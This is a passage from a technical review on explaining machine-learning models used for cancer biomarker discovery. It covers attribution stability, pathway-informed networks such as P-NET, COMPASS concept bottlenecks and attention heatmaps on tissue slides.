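The choice of background genes matters as much as the correction. Suppose a pathway has 200 genes, all among the 15,000 that are active in a tissue. A random list of 100 active genes will contain 1.3 of them on average. If the researcher calculates chance against all 60,660 annotated genes, including silent ones, the expected number is only 0.33, so the random list appears to contain four times as many pathway genes as expected by chance. The CellNet analysis avoided this by using the panel of genes it had analysed as the background.

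Enrichment can also miss a pathway that matters. Genes in a pathway tend to rise and fall together, so a model may rely on only one or two of them, and an attribution method will then give the rest scores near zero. *LaCoGSEA* (2026) warns that this can impair rank-based enrichment methods, which look for many genes from a pathway clustered near the top of the whole ranking. Its own method trains a network to compress the expression data, then ranks every gene by its correlation with each compressed variable rather than by attribution scores.

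### A test on 33 tumour types

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) combined these checks on a single classifier. The classifier used all 60,660 gene features from TCGA and distinguished 33 tumour types with 93.1% accuracy on test samples. Gradient times input ranked the genes, and some of its choices were ones a pathologist would hope to see, including KLK3 (the prostate protein PSA), ALB (albumin, from the liver), TG (a thyroid protein) and SFTPB (a protein that lines the lungs).

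A gene list can pass an enrichment test without containing any information about what the classifier learned. The classifier's ranked genes had 54 significant associations with published signatures of how cells respond to experimental disturbances, compared with an average of 14.9 for random gene sets matched for expression. But rankings by mean expression and rankings from untrained networks also beat the random sets, and their associations fitted the right tissues.

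Removing genes separated the rankings better. Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. The margin, in logits, is how far the model's raw score for one tumour type exceeds its scores for the others.

| Source of the ranking | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
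| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient, trained network | less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar expression | less than 1 |

The trained rankings did best, which is evidence that they are faithful, but the untrained network's ranking still achieved about 70% of the effect. This is probably because gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the gene's level, so even random gradients push highly expressed genes up the list. In a given tumour type, those genes often encode the organ's own products, and a classifier can use them to recognise the organ. The plain gradient can instead give a high score to a gene that the tumour barely expresses, and replacing that gene changes almost nothing.

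The lists were not very stable. The mean Jaccard index was 0.20 between different model configurations and 0.23 between random initialisations. If the lists are of equal length, two of them would share about a third of their genes. That is far more than chance would give with 60,660 genes, but a laboratory that picked its candidates from one run would have picked many different ones from the next.

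Grundy concluded that the signatures mostly reflect the tissue a tumour came from rather than processes specific to cancer. The gene-selection study that filtered out sample quality supports this conclusion, because its classifier's remaining errors mostly confused colon and rectal cancers, which arise in very similar tissue. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the classifier uses markers of the organ, but the ranking provides little evidence that any of those genes helps a tumour grow.

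### Why correlated genes swap places

Part of this instability comes from correlated genes. In the earlier SHAP example, genes A and B are either both high or both low in every patient, and the model uses only A. Training with a different seed could just as easily produce a model that uses only B. The two models give every patient the same prediction, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. Interventional SHAP gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of zero in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

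Conditional SHAP would give each gene 0.15 in both models, a tie. But real genes are rarely perfect copies, and small differences between near-copies can rank either one first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that switching to conditional SHAP does not remove the problem when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

They also prove a general limit on rankings under collinearity, the statistical term for strongly correlated inputs. The proof uses narrow definitions of three properties:

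- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the idea that many equally good models can explain the same data differently. The four-line proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including one that scores B higher. To be faithful to that model, the ranking must put B above A. The researchers verified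 the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

The theorem depends heavily on its definitions. A ranking counts as unstable if even one model gives a different order, and "faithful" means only that the ranking follows the order of the attribution scores, whether or not those scores describe the model well. The theorem therefore does not establish how often rankings change in practice. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data and training involves chance, each order is equally likely. The problem can be avoided in three cases: the features are uncorrelated, the training procedure always produces the same model, or the procedure has a built-in preference among features.

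Some models make the swings larger. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so whichever of two correlated features the first tree picks absorbs their shared signal and leaves the other with little to add. At a correlation of 0.9, the simple theory predicts that the model will use the first feature about 5.3 times as often as the second. In simulations, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Trees in a random forest train independently, so credit should even out between the two features as the forest grows, though the researchers derived that result without testing it.

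For real data, the team used the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, such as radius and area, rather than genes. They trained 50 boosted-tree models with different seeds and counted how often pairs of measurements changed places in the SHAP ranking (the flip rate). A flip rate of 50% means the order of the pair is random. In the measurement names, "worst" refers to the largest nuclei in a sample.

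| Pair of measurements | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Rankings flip when two features are both correlated and about equally important. The two measurements in the last row are strongly correlated, but their order hardly ever changes because one is much more important in the models.

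These figures probably overstate the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed which samples the team used for training and testing. Across all 435 pairs, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. When the team kept the test samples fixed, that fell to 23%. Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above the 10% threshold. Random error in the SHAP calculation accounted for little of this, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the team repeated the calculation on one fixed network.

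Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had at least one correlated pair of features with a flip rate above 10%. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93%. Gene expression datasets have thousands of features, many of them correlated, so the same problem is likely there, although the flip rates for individual pairs will differ.

### Retraining on proteins, lipids and metabolites

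Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, tested SHAP on data closer to biomarker work. They measured proteins, lipids (fats) and metabolites (small molecules that cells make or use) in laboratory-grown lung cancer cells, some of them infected with influenza. Their networks processed each type of molecule separately, then combined the results to predict whether a sample was infected, or with which virus. Because the networks predicted infection, the study provides evidence about SHAP's consistency but not about cancer biomarkers themselves.

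The network was retrained ten times under each condition. Even the metabolites with the best average rank sometimes fell from the top 1% to the middle of the list. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally appeared near the top, so a laboratory relying on a single run could have pursued a molecule that most other runs ranked low.

The team then added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data, which changed the ranking of the real molecules. To counter this, they enlarged the part of the network that handled the noisy data and shrank the other part. In a small network, this made the rankings steadier but reduced accuracy. In a larger one, the rankings were steadier when the team left the layer sizes unchanged. They found no layer-sizing rule that worked in both cases.

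The unstable lists were still useful for prediction. On the harder task, the networks had an average AUC of 0.71 or 0.76, depending on how they combined the data. Simple random forests trained on only the top 10% of molecules scored 0.75 and 0.71. Many different subsets evidently carry enough information for prediction, so good performance from a shortlist is weak evidence that it contains the right molecules.

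### When two methods disagree

Even without retraining, two attribution methods can give different explanations of the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement does not necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong.

They reply that the methods often compute different quantities. A score depends on how the method handles a missing feature, which reference it compares the patient with, the path it takes between them, which altered copies of the patient's data it counts as nearby, and, for some neural network methods, the rule for passing credit back through the layers. A gene that every patient expresses at the same high level can score well with integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline and zero with SHAP against other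 patients, and both scores are correct. In their view, one usually can't say which method is right without first saying what the explanation is for.

This reply doesn't justify a ranking that fails the removal test, since a gene isn't important to the model in any useful sense if replacing it, along with the other top genes, changes nothing. It also doesn't apply to changes after retraining with the same method and settings but a new seed. It does mean that a biomarker study should check that SHAP and LIME share a baseline before treating their agreement as confirmation or their disagreement as refutation.

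### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to group correlated genes and report a single importance score for the group. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with features whose correlation is above 0.5 and stating that the group's total is stable but the order within it is not. They add that a modeller may choose any member of the group, since the choice does not affect the quality of the model. However, the choice can matter biologically. If 12 genes rise and fall together, perhaps only one of them drives the tumour or makes a protein that a drug can reach. The group score does not show which one, so the laboratory has to test all 12.

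Another remedy is to average the scores over many models. The researchers' method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, the flip rate for correlated pairs was 16% to 19% with one model and about 3% to 4% with an average of 25. Resampling patients for the SHAP calculation takes less computation, but it did not reduce the flip rate, because the model stayed the same.

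The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. To keep the flip rate at 5% or less, the team's formula is:

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores, and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ is only 0.15 times σ, and the formula gives about 120 models. Averaging 25 models left that pair with a flip rate of 30%. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but the team had trained only 50, so there was probably just one such average and no other to compare it with.

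Training 25 tree ensembles on a few hundred features takes minutes, but training 25 large neural networks on 60,660 genes takes a great deal of computation. Averaging the scores across models also makes them less faithful to the one model a hospital runs, because the average describes what models of this kind tend to use. A cancer researcher looking for candidate genes will usually want the average, but someone investigating why the hospital's software misjudged a patient needs the scores from that particular model, with a warning about the unstable pairs.

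The third option is to report how far each gene's rank could move, and leave genes unranked when the data cannot separate them. Caraker and colleagues test a pair of genes by training several models and dividing the average gap between the two scores by its standard error. If gene A's score minus gene B's is +2, −1, +3, 0 and +1 in five models, the average gap is 1, the standard error is 0.71 and the ratio is 1.4. Their threshold is 1.96, so the two genes count as tied. That threshold is lenient for five models, since a standard t-test would require 2.78.

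In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how far down a list the order can be trusted. They run the attribution method 50 times on one patient, estimate the spread of each feature's scores, and find the longest stretch of top features whose spreads stay clearly apart. They keep the model fixed, so their results capture only the randomness in the attribution method. On a heart disease dataset, SHAP's reliable stretch was at least as long as LIME's for 74% of patients. The same calculation could use scores from retrained models, and the reliable stretch might then be very short for correlated genes.

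When Caraker and colleagues used confidence intervals in their simulations, the flip rate fell to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but the method ordered only about 22 of the 40 correlated pairs and left the rest unranked. Where computing resources allow, Claborne and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of computing the scores over several training runs and checking how much each molecule's rank varies before choosing candidates. A gene that ranks between 2nd and 9th in every run is a much safer choice for a year of laboratory work than one that ranks first in one run and 400th in the next.

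## Explanations built from pathways and immune processes

A gene that ranks near the top every time researchers retrain a model is a good biomarker candidate, but clinicians still need to know what the gene does. Some researchers therefore build models whose results refer to named processes, such as DNA repair or the activity of one type of immune cell.

Looking at pathways can also reveal similarities between patients that a gene list misses. The TP53 gene makes p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. One prostate tumour may lose p53 through a mutation in TP53, while another has a normal TP53 gene but extra copies of MDM4, whose protein blocks p53. A gene list would show a different altered gene for each patient, but the same pathway has failed in both. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* argues more generally that tumours vary too much for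 single markers to sort patients reliably, so signals from whole pathways might do better.

In *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) examined 42 studies and argued that biologists and oncologists interpret a model through biology rather than mathematics. They suggested that the best explanation for them would be a mechanism built into the model, such as a gene activation pathway, with an expert then checking the results against known biology. This check can show whether an explanation is biologically plausible, but not whether it reflects how the model made its prediction.

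Researchers build biological processes into models in two main ways. They structure a neural network's connections to match a database of known pathways, or they make every prediction pass through a short list of named quantities, called a concept bottleneck.

### P-NET, layer by layer

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values it receives by weights learned in training, adds them up and passes on the result. In an ordinary "dense" network, every node connects to every node in the next layer, and no node stands for anything in particular. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-NET, a network in which each node stands for a gene or a pathway and each connection for a known relationship.

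The P-NET study used 1,013 prostate cancers, and the network's task was to tell 680 primary tumours from 333 metastatic ones that had stopped responding to hormone treatment. The input has three values for each of 9,229 genes: whether it is mutated, has many extra copies, or is deleted. The next layer has one node per gene, which receives only that gene's values. Five layers of pathways follow, copied from Reactome, a curated database, with narrow pathways feeding the broader ones that contain them. The original paper reports 3,007 pathways, while a later count found 3,073. After the gene layer and each pathway layer, a small predictor estimates the probability that the tumour is metastatic, and P-NET averages these estimates to get its answer.

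A mask, which is a table of ones and zeros, enforces the wiring:

y = f[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

Here x holds the values from the previous layer and W holds the weights. M has a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else, and ∗ multiplies M and W entry by entry. The constant b is learned, and f is the tanh function, which squeezes the result to between −1 and 1.

In a small example, three gene nodes have the values 0.6 (TP53), 0.5 (MDM4) and 0.9 (AR, the receptor for male hormones). Their weights to a p53 pathway node are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and b is zero. If the database links only TP53 and MDM4 to the pathway, the mask removes AR. The weighted sum is 0.48 + 0.25 = 0.73, and the node's value is about 0.62. AR can't affect the output through this node, however useful it is for the prediction.

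The mask also reduces the number of weights to about 71,000, from more than 270 million in a dense network with the same nodes. Most of the reduction comes from the first step, where P-NET uses 27,687 weights, while connecting all 27,687 inputs to all 9,229 genes would take about 255 million.

P-NET had an AUC of 0.93 and outperformed several standard methods. In two outside groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Patients whose primary tumours it misclassified as metastatic were more likely to relapse, as measured by blood tests.

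Elmarakeby and colleagues scored the nodes with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares a patient's prediction with a baseline and divides the difference among the nodes in a layer. They summed each node's scores over the test patients and took the absolute value of the sum, so opposite effects in different patients cancel out, unlike in a SHAP ranking. If a node's number of connections was more than five standard deviations above average, they also divided its score by that number, because nodes in very many pathways can score highly for that reason alone.

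The top genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known drivers of prostate cancer. However, the metastatic tumours had all been through hormone treatment, so a change that helps a tumour survive the treatment, such as extra copies of AR, would separate the two groups even if it did not help the cancer spread.

MDM4 was a less expected result, and the team tested it in the laboratory. In an existing screen of 17,255 gene sequences in one prostate cancer cell line, cells that overproduced MDM4 tended to resist the hormone-blocking drug enzalutamide. When the team disabled MDM4, the viability of four cell lines fell by about 50% to 80%. Cell lines with normal TP53 were also more sensitive to a drug that blocks MDM4 and its relative MDM2. These results support a claim about the biology of prostate cancer cells, but a claim about treatment would need evidence from patients. The experiments also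 tested a gene, not the pathway nodes.

### How the wiring biases the scores

P-NET's published ranking came from a single training run. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained it 50 more times with different random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar scores, but others changed considerably, and the original's top pathway in each of the last two pathway layers came second. DTox, a pathway network that predicts drug toxicity, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two trained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one copy's ranking could be almost the reverse of another's.

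The researchers then tested whether the network's wiring affected the scores. They altered the data so that every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic sample and normal in every primary one. Each gene now predicted the sample type perfectly, so any difference between node scores had to come from the wiring. Some nodes still scored far higher than others, and the same ones did so across repeated runs.

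They also shuffled the labels, leaving the network nothing real to learn. Its AUC on test data fell to about 0.5, but the node scores were again reproducible and similar in scale to those from the true labels. Scores were higher for nodes that many other nodes could reach, directly or indirectly, and for nodes that lay on many of the shortest paths through the network. P-NET's own adjustment accounts only for direct connections, so it missed most of this bias.

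The correction puts both sets of scores on the same scale, then subtracts each node's average score under shuffled labels from its average score under the true ones. The corrected scores for AR and MDM4 stayed well above zero. The score for TP53 was negative, probably because the gene takes part in so many pathways. P-NET scores TP53 highly even when the labels are random, so its high score is not evidence that the gene is important in prostate cancer, though it may still be.

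Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers separately. The raw scores were strongly correlated between cancers (0.55 to 0.83), which suggests that they mostly reflected the network structure the models shared. After correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47. Subtracting one noisy set of scores from another would also lower the correlations, so this result is stronger evidence against the raw scores than for the corrected ones. Such controls were rare in the 25 similar models the researchers reviewed. One had been trained more than once, and one other had been compared with a version trained on shuffled labels.

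A stricter control replaces the pathways with random connections. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models this way in *Sparsity is All You Need*, keeping the number of connections per node the same and running each version 20 times. None did significantly worse with random connections, and three did significantly better. The table shows those three and P-NET. Higher is better on every measure.

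| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The differences are tiny, and real pathways gave no advantage. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that these models do well because they have few connections, which helps when there are many genes and few patients. The original P-NET study compared the network with dense networks and standard methods, so it could not separate the effect of having few connections from the effect of basing them on real pathways.

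DeepKEGG's top 100 features included 21 known tumour genes when the model was wired with real pathways and 20 when it was wired at random. Each pathway node in the random version contains an arbitrary set of genes, so good accuracy and a sensible gene list are not evidence that the pathway names are meaningful.

Other work found that real wiring does help. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, a model of how cells respond to disturbances performed 24% better on average with the true biological network than with a randomised one. *NetNorM* used a gene network to predict survival from mutations, and the real network outperformed all ten shuffled versions for melanoma and eight of ten for lung cancer. Wiring may matter more for following an effect from one molecule to the next, as in the cell study, but that does not explain the survival results. Developers who want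 to claim that the biological network improves their model need to test it against a randomly wired copy.

P-NET's developers have since tested it by planting an artificial signal in one gene and checking whether the network found it (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*). Whenever the network predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. It missed even strong signals in genes altered in only about one sample in 1,000. When the team added inherited variants to the real prostate data, predictions did not improve, but BRCA2, an established risk gene for metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th out of 4,854 genes. These results support P-NET's gene scores when the model predicts well, but the tests did not cover its pathway scores.

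### COMPASS and its immune concepts

Immune checkpoint inhibitors, such as pembrolizumab, release a brake on the immune cells that attack tumours, but most patients do not respond. COMPASS, which Wanxiang Shen, Intae Moon and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, uses gene expression in a tumour sample taken before treatment to predict who will respond.

COMPASS takes the patient's cancer type and the expression of 15,672 genes as input. A transformer, the kind of network that language models use, processes the genes together. According to Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, the model then condenses them into scores for 132 published gene signatures, which are sets of genes that mark a cell type or process. From those scores it produces 43 concepts, such as plasma cells, cytotoxic T cells and cell proliferation. The classifier makes the final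 prediction from these concepts and an entry for cancer type.

The preprint *Generalizable AI predicts immunotherapy outcomes across cancers and treatments* counts all 44 as immune concepts, but one of them is cancer type, which is not an immune process. Some cancers respond more often than others, and the classifier can use that difference even if no immune concept explains it.

Response data are scarce, so the developers first trained COMPASS on 10,184 tumours of 33 types without outcome data. The model took three expression profiles at a time and learned to represent the two related ones more similarly to each other than to the third. The developers then trained it to predict response, and tested it, using 1,133 patients from 16 cohorts covering seven cancers. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 346 of these patients (30.5%).

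In the main test, COMPASS was trained on all cohorts but one and predicted responses in the one left out, with each cohort left out in turn. It improved average accuracy by 8.5% over the next-best method, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits data where responders are a minority, by 15.7%. A model that predicted "no response" for everyone would be right for 69.5% of these patients, so accuracy alone can mislead. In a harder test, methods were trained on one cohort and had to beat a reference accuracy on another. COMPASS succeeded in 163 of 240 pairings and the best earlier method in 130, so COMPASS still failed about a third of the time.

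Hashim, Soboczenski and Cairns (2026), in *BIOCOMPASS*, could obtain only eight of the cohorts. On those, COMPASS had an accuracy of 63%, which rose to 70% when they added information about the treatment and trained the model to match outside biomarkers. The original model would be expected to do worse here than in the published tests because it had only half the cohorts to train on.

The Zitnik Lab's *COMPASS Immunotherapy Treatment Prediction Tool* returns a yes-or-no prediction and a ranked list of concepts. The sample output gives "CD8+ T cells" a score of 0.85 and "NK cells" 0.72. It includes no margin of error or comparison with other patients, so a clinician can't tell whether 0.85 is unusual.

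The developers emphasise the concepts more when explaining patients with unexpected outcomes. Inflamed tumours contain many immune cells and ought to respond, but some do not. COMPASS pointed to several possible reasons: signalling by TGF-β, a molecule that can suppress immune responses; blood vessels that keep immune cells out; poorly functioning helper T cells; and a shortage of B cells. It could also help explain why some patients respond even though their tumours seem to lack immune cells. Pathology in Practice's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs* reports that some of these patients had gene expression that suggested other kinds of immune activity.

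These accounts are more useful to researchers than a gene list because each one suggests an experiment, such as blocking TGF-β. But the resistance mechanisms are still untested hypotheses, because the developers already knew how these patients had fared, and with 43 concepts to choose from, at least one will look unfavourable in almost any tumour.

The main limitation of COMPASS is that all its patients received checkpoint inhibitors. In a held-out trial of the checkpoint inhibitor atezolizumab for urothelial cancer, 86% of predicted responders were alive after a year, compared with 40% of predicted non-responders. The developers acknowledge that, without a comparison group on another treatment, they cannot tell whether COMPASS is prognostic or predictive. Harvard Medical School's *Tool could eventually identify which patients will benefit most* therefore describes a possible future use that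 these results do not yet establish.

Age, sex and tumour stage were also recorded inconsistently across the cohorts, so a concept score might partly reflect how advanced the cancer was. The developers say that nobody should deny a patient immunotherapy based on COMPASS alone.

### Whether a node means what its name says

A pathway node can only represent the genes that a database assigns to it. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, a study of the genetics of inflammatory bowel disease, could link only a third of its genes to a pathway in KEGG, another widely used database. The other genes could not contribute through any pathway, however important they were. In this study too, random wiring performed at least as well as the real pathways.

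Many genes also belong to several pathways. Suppose TP53 feeds separate nodes for cell division, DNA repair and cell death. A TP53 mutation changes all three, and the network may learn to pass the signal through any of them. An explanation that names "cell death" could then mean only that TP53 is mutated. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a critical review, notes that these networks, like enrichment analysis, have difficulty balancing specific pathways with few genes against broad ones with many.

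The direction of a pathway score can be arbitrary. In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration* (2025), Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues trained 2,560 networks on breast cancer data to see how well pathway scores repeat. Their networks compress each pathway's genes into one number and then reconstruct the original data from those numbers. A high number can mean either an active or an inactive pathway, because the reconstruction works equally well both ways. When the team averaged several networks, they therefore reversed any score that ran opposite to its counterpart in the first network. Switching off random pathways during training made the networks agree more, but switching off too many made predictions worse.

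Concept bottlenecks have a subtler problem, which researchers call leakage. In the standard design, experts label the concepts in the training data, and training penalises errors in both the concepts and the final prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms of leakage. A concept's score can carry information about another concept, or about the outcome, beyond what the true concept contains. For the outcome, the condition is:

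I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ĉᵢ is the model's score for concept i, Cᵢ is the true concept and Y is the outcome. For example, a "B cells" concept might score 0.91 for patients at one hospital and 0.87 at another. A reader would take both scores to mean B cells are present, while the classifier uses the difference to identify the hospital and predicts from that hospital's response rate.

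Accurate concepts can still leak, so measuring concept accuracy won't reveal leakage. One test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels are then unrelated to the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. One common design did far better than chance because its classifier used information in the exact values of the concept scores. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes comparing how well the model's concept scores and the true concept labels predict the outcome. If the scores predict it better, they contain information that the labels don't. Another option is to prevent leakage by rounding every concept score to yes or no before it reaches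 the classifier, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc bottleneck.

These tests need true concept labels. COMPASS's concepts are named after the gene signatures that feed into them, and Hashim and colleagues point out that the model is trained without checking the concepts against outside biomarkers. A leakage test would need independent measurements, such as counts of B cells in stained tissue from the same tumours.

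Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage because a list of concepts is almost never complete. If the list lacks something the outcome depends on, a model without leakage has to be less accurate. In a test on identifying bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 48% of the time, while a model that could also use 500 unnamed quantities was right 73% of the time. The second model's concept scores were about as accurate as the first's, and correcting them by hand still improved its predictions. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about the same as two copies of the model without leakage (4.5).

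This good behaviour depended on an extra training term that penalises mistakes the model makes when it is given the true concepts. Without the term, the overlap fell to 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information fills gaps in the concept list and stays separate from the concepts. He argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model. He accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but considers that a problem of neural networks in general.

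The defence is persuasive when the user mainly wants the right answer, such as the name of a bird, but weaker for biomarker discovery, where the researcher wants the explanation. The extra 25 points of accuracy came through the 500 unnamed quantities, and in a tumour model those would be the ones worth investigating.

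## Explaining biomarkers predicted from tissue slides

A biologist can look up the gene or pathway that a score refers to, but models that read tissue slides start from pixels, which have no names. These models can now predict molecular biomarkers from slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the dyes pathology laboratories use routinely. This could save money and tissue, because testing for markers such as HER2 or MSI normally takes extra sections of the tumour. To explain a prediction, researchers need to know which part of the tissue mattered and which of its features mattered. Most published explanations identify only the part of the tissue.

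### From a stained slide to one prediction

Most slide models use multiple instance learning, which means they learn from one label for the whole slide, such as "TP53 mutated", and nobody marks the areas where the mutation might be visible. Software removes the blank glass from the slide image and cuts the tissue into thousands of square patches. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) used patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each about 0.13 mm wide.

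A pathology foundation model, a large image network pretrained on many slides, then turns each patch into a list of numbers. Virchow2, for example, was trained on 3.1 million slides and produces 2,560 numbers per patch. Developers usually leave the foundation model unchanged and train a much smaller network to combine the patches.

The simplest common way to combine them is attention pooling, a weighted average in which the network learns how to set the weights. Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026), in *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, used this version:

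eᵢ = wᵀ[tanh(Vzᵢ) ⊙ σ(Uzᵢ)]

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

s = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ

ŷ = σ(cᵀs + b)

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for patch i, shortened to 256 entries. The learned weights V, U and w turn that list into a single score, eᵢ. As in P-NET, tanh keeps values between −1 and 1. The σ function keeps them between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the σ part works as a gate that can shrink the tanh part. The second line converts the scores into attention weights aᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. The third line averages the patches using those weights, and the last turns the average into one probability for the slide, using the learned values c and b.

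### What an attention heatmap leaves out

To make a heatmap, software colours each patch by its attention weight and lays the colours over the slide. The model has already calculated the weights, so the heatmap takes almost no extra computation, which is probably one reason attention heatmaps are so common.

However, the weight is only one of two factors in a patch's contribution. Before the final conversion to a probability, patch i adds aᵢ × cᵀzᵢ to the total. The second factor is the patch's evidence for or against the prediction. It can be positive or negative, and the heatmap omits it. Suppose a slide has only three patches, b is zero, and the model predicts a mutation:

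| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence for the mutation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |

The contributions sum to 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. Patch 1 lowers the predicted probability of the mutation, although it is the brightest patch on the heatmap and a reader would naturally take it as the reason for the prediction. If we delete it, the other two weights rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, the total rises to 3.5, and the probability to 97%.

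The weights are also relative. They add up to 1 on every slide, so even a slide with nothing relevant on it has a brightest patch.

A high weight also doesn't identify which feature of a patch mattered. Each patch contains many cells, and its weight might come from the shape of the nuclei, the immune cells between them, the surrounding fibrous tissue or the shade of the stain. *CPathOGen* (2026) makes the same point about heatmaps in general, that showing where a model focuses doesn't reveal which tissue feature affected its output.

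### A test of six heatmap methods

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested whether heatmaps are faithful to the model. Their test, called patch flipping, resembles the gene-removal tests but needs no substitute values, because a slide model accepts any number of patches and the software can simply leave some out. (A slide without any of its tumour might still look unlike anything in the training data, although the researchers argue that this problem doesn't arise.)

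For each heatmap, the software sorts the patches by score and divides them into 100 equal groups. It removes the highest-scoring group, reruns the model, removes the next group, and continues until nothing is left. Then it starts again from the full slide and removes the lowest-scoring groups first. If the heatmap is faithful, the prediction should collapse quickly in the first run and hold up for a long time in the second. The final score is the difference between the two averages:

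SRG = (average prediction, lowest first) − (average prediction, highest first)

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the difference between the two averages, so averages of 0.85 and 0.25 give an SRG of 0.60. A heatmap of random scores should have an SRG close to zero.

The researchers compared attention with five other methods. Two of them, gradient times input and integrated gradients, also score genes. A third uses squared gradients. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the model's output backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. The fifth, Single, runs the model on one patch at a time and uses each result as that patch's score.

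The test covered ten datasets. Four involved classification: finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck cancer, and detecting TP53 mutations in lung cancer. Two involved predicting a number, either the expression of the gene AURKA or a score for a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer. The other four involved predicting survival in breast, brain, kidney and colorectal cancers. Testing each dataset with two foundation models and three ways of combining patches gave 60 settings.

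The team ranked the six methods and a set of random scores from 1 (best) to 7 on each slide. The Single method had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in several settings attention heatmaps were hardly more faithful than random scores. Attention was more competitive on classification tasks, especially the easy task of finding tumour in lymph nodes.

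LRP was best for transformers, in which patches exchange information before the model pools them, and Single was best for the other two designs. Single often only ranks patches, so tissue that counts against a prediction can look the same as irrelevant tissue. On one breast cancer slide, both methods highlighted the same part of the tumour as evidence of the DNA-repair defect, but only LRP distinguished a small area of contrary evidence from the large irrelevant area.

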